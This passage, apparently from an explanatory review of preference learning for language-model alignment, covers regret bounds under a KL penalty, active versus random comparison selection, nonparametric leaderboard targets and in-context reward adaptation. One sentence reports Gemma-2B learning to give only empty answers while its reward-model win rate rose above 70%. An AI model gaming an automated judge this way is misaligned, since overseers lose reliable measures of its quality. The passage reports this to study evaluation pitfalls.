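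This works because of the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for any answer is between $e^{-\beta}$ and $e^{\beta}$ times its probability under the base policy. With $\beta=1$, an answer can become at most 2.7 times less common, so the policy keeps producing answers that look bad, and feedback on them can correct mistaken estimates. As a result, the total shortfall from the best policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles the logarithm. The best earlier bound for general preferences grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so it would increase 32-fold. But the new bound also contains a factor of $e^{\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=10$.

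Wu and colleagues prove this both for Bradley–Terry rewards and for general preference models, which can represent cycles. Both proofs require the true model to be among the candidates that the engineers fit. If it isn't, active learning bias could arise even though nobody chose the questions to be informative, because the compared pairs change as the policy changes. Wu and colleagues ran experiments with simulated choices among six actions, using linear models of the correct form. Greedy sampling did slightly worse than methods that favor uncertain options, but its shortfall grew at a similar rate.

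### Chosen and random comparisons

Experiments on language models disagree about how much active selection helps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared active selection with random selection in online DPO, using datasets of 10,000 examples and models with up to 7 billion parameters. The active rule kept the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied scores.

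On a harmlessness task with a strong reward model as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version 61.5% of the time after active selection and 60.9% after random selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection did better for all three models tested. Qwen3-1.7B's win rate was 85.1% after random selection and 66.4% after active selection. Active selection also made each cycle of questions and updates take 20 times as long. However, the small Gemma-2B model lost much of its general ability in some runs with random selection, and active selection prevented this.

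Win rates scored by an automated judge can be misleading, though. In one run, Gemma-2B learned to give only empty answers, yet its win rate measured with the reward model rose above 70%.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found large gains from active selection. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a rule picked two of them, and an AI judge labeled the pair. The researchers used the labeled pairs to fine-tune one model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table gives each model's improvement over the base model, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned model's score is its average on four benchmarks, and the reward model's is its score on RewardBench 2.

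| Rule for picking two answers | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that may each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap on an optimistic estimate | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the rules that look for large gaps gave better models than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match a full dataset collected without active selection. Rules designed to find the best answer, or to reduce uncertainty, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. Melikidze and colleagues explain that two strong answers give a noisier training signal than a strong and a weak one. Choosing pairs with large gaps is the opposite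 of choice balance, which favors near-ties.

The active rule of Oh and colleagues also favored large gaps, so the rule alone can't explain the different results. A more likely explanation is that thirty models of very different quality produce many clear contrasts, while a single policy's answers to a prompt tend to be similar.

Melikidze and colleagues also tested an even simpler rule, which always pairs answers from a large and a small Qwen model and labels the large model's answer the winner. This rule produced the best fine-tuned model (+0.137) but by far the worst reward model (+0.100). This fits the earlier result that when winners and losers come from two separate sources, the learned score measures what distinguishes the sources.

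Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in the number of choices needed. Their full method, using fewer than 20,000 choices, matched ordinary RLHF using 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold reduction at a million choices. Active selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction, because the method also updates the policy continuously and makes a small change to the training signal that prevents a late collapse in performance.

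None of these experiments used human labelers, and none varied the choice model to test the effect of a wrong one. Asghari and colleagues generated choices from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the model they trained. This tests whether a small network can learn a complicated reward, but the learner assumed the correct link function and all the choices came from one reward. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* rated each answer separately and chose the one with the higher average, so only noise in the ratings could produce cyclic preferences. Benchmarks that check only which answer a reward model ranks first would also miss errors in the size of the reward differences between answers.

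### Choosing a target instead of a model

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model assumes a particular model of how people choose, and also determines which summary of their choices the fit produces if that assumption is false. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) separates the assumption from the summary for leaderboards that rank language models. It imposes no parametric form on the choice probabilities for each prompt, and defines the ranking score as a known function of those probabilities, averaged over prompts.

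The analyst chooses the function. One option is the average win rate. Another is a Bradley–Terry projection, the least-squares fit of scores to the log-odds with every pair counted equally. A further option is rank centrality, which imagines a rater who keeps moving from one model to another, more often toward models that people prefer, and scores each model by the share of time the rater spends on it. In the invented example from the beginning, where A beats each of its rivals 60% to 40% and B beats C 90% to 10%, the three targets give these scores:

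| Option | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry projection | Rank centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.27 | 40% |
| B | 65% | 0.60 | 35% |
| C | 25% | −0.87 | 25% |

Rank centrality puts A first, and the other two put B first. None of them is misspecified, because none relies on a model of how people choose. An analyst can still pick the wrong target for the purpose, but that is an explicit decision about what to reward, which others can dispute.

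An explicit target also stays the same when the data collection changes. When the engineers in that example left out the comparison of A and C, the Bradley–Terry fit ranked A first instead of B. If they had used an explicit target covering all three pairs, they would have found that they couldn't compute it without that comparison.

To estimate the target, Frauen and colleagues train a classifier to predict choices and then correct its errors:

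$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[F(\hat P(x_i))+\sum_{j\ne k}\frac{s_{i,jk}}{q_{jk}(x_i)}\,J_{jk}\,\big(y_{i,jk}-\hat P_{jk}(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $F$ is the chosen function and $\hat P(x_i)$ contains the predicted choice probabilities for prompt $x_i$. The indicator $s$ is 1 if someone judged models $j$ and $k$ on that prompt, $q$ is the probability that $s = 1$, and $y$ is the answer. $J$ measures how strongly the target depends on that pair.

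Suppose model A beats model B on 80% of 500 coding prompts and 40% of 500 poetry prompts, so its true win rate is 60%. People judge half of the coding prompts but only 5% of the poetry prompts, and A wins about 210 of the 275 judgments, or 76%. Suppose also that a poor classifier predicts a 70% chance of A winning on every prompt. On the judged coding prompts, A has 25 more wins than predicted, and each counts twice because half of the prompts were judged. On the judged poetry prompts, A has 7.5 fewer wins than predicted, and each counts 20 times because one in 20 was judged. The correction is $(50-150)/1000=-0.10$, which lowers the classifier's estimate from 70% to the true 60%.

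In simulations by Frauen and colleagues, the correction cut the estimation error by roughly half or more. Nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true score in 85% to 97% of runs with the correction, and in 5% to 20% without it. A version that assumed choices follow a Bradley–Terry model was more accurate than the version without that assumption when the choices did follow the model, and less accurate when they departed from it.

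The target also determines which comparisons are worth buying. Frauen and colleagues label a pair with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the answer}\times(\text{influence on the target})^2}{\text{cost}}},$$

with a minimum, so that every pair has some chance of selection. For the average win rate, every pair has the same influence, and an evenly split pair gets labels 1.7 times as often as one that splits 90% to 10%. For the Bradley–Terry projection, the ratio reverses. That target depends on log-odds, which are hardest to measure when one side nearly always wins. Someone who assumes a Bradley–Terry model can estimate a large gap by adding up small ones, but without the assumption each pair's log-odds needs its own data.

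The gains from this rule were small. At the same budget, its average error was 4% to 15% lower than that of random labeling, and the confidence intervals overlapped for all three targets.

Frauen and colleagues also applied the estimator to Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models and nearly 33,000 prompts. The rankings mostly agreed with a published one, though some models ranked higher or lower depending on the choice of target. The method requires that every relevant pair has a reasonable chance of a vote and that, for a given prompt, whether people vote doesn't depend on what they would have answered. Like any average over voters, it also pools people with different tastes.

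This approach suits leaderboards because the same 20 models appear repeatedly. But reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so no weighting of existing votes can replace a model that generalizes. Engineers can still use an explicit target to evaluate the finished policies.

### Inferring a new person's reward

A system could infer each person's reward from a few of their earlier choices instead of averaging over people. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer to do this without retraining for each person. It takes a list of comparisons with one person's answers and predicts that person's next choice. The method allows rewards to differ between people, but it still assumes that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, with a logistic link and a single score per option. That score is a weighted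 sum of known features.

For their proofs, Sun and colleagues use a simplified transformer that predicts

$$P(\text{first option})=\sigma\Big(\Big[\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}z_l\,x_l\Big]^{\!\top}U\,x\Big).$$

Here $x_l$ is the difference in features between the options in an earlier comparison, $z_l$ is +1 or −1 depending on the answer, and $x$ is the difference in the new comparison. The matrix $U$ comes from training on many people and is the same for everyone. Sun and colleagues prove that this prediction can stay wrong for some people even with unlimited answers.

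Suppose there is one feature and the options always differ in it by one unit. After many answers, the average in brackets approaches 0.46 for a person whose weight on the feature is 1, and 0.96 for a person whose weight is 4. If $U$ is 2.16, the prediction is right for the first person. For the second, the model behaves as if the weight were 2.09 and predicts that the person will choose the better option 89% of the time, instead of the true 98%.

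This limit comes from applying one fixed linear rule to everybody. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on one person's answers would recover the weights, given enough varied comparisons. The theorem therefore doesn't support Sun and colleagues' description of the result as a fundamental limit of binary choices.

The proposed remedy is to use response times. Under the drift-diffusion model, the average signed answer divided by the average response time is proportional to the reward gap, so a fixed linear rule works for any weights. The averages come from several annotators who share the same reward and answer the same questions, and such data is hard to get for a new user.

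In simulations, a GPT-2 model predicted the choices of people with unfamiliar tastes correctly 69% of the time from their past choices alone and 88% of the time when it also had response times. For familiar tastes, response times lowered its accuracy slightly, from 93% to 91%. Sun and colleagues also used choices that 42 people made between pairs of foods. With 16 earlier choices from each person, adding response times raised accuracy on people outside the training group from 63% to 71%. Unlike the experiments on active selection, this test used human choices, but the features were each participant's own ratings of the foods. The inputs therefore already contained much of what each person liked, which the text of two language model answers would not.
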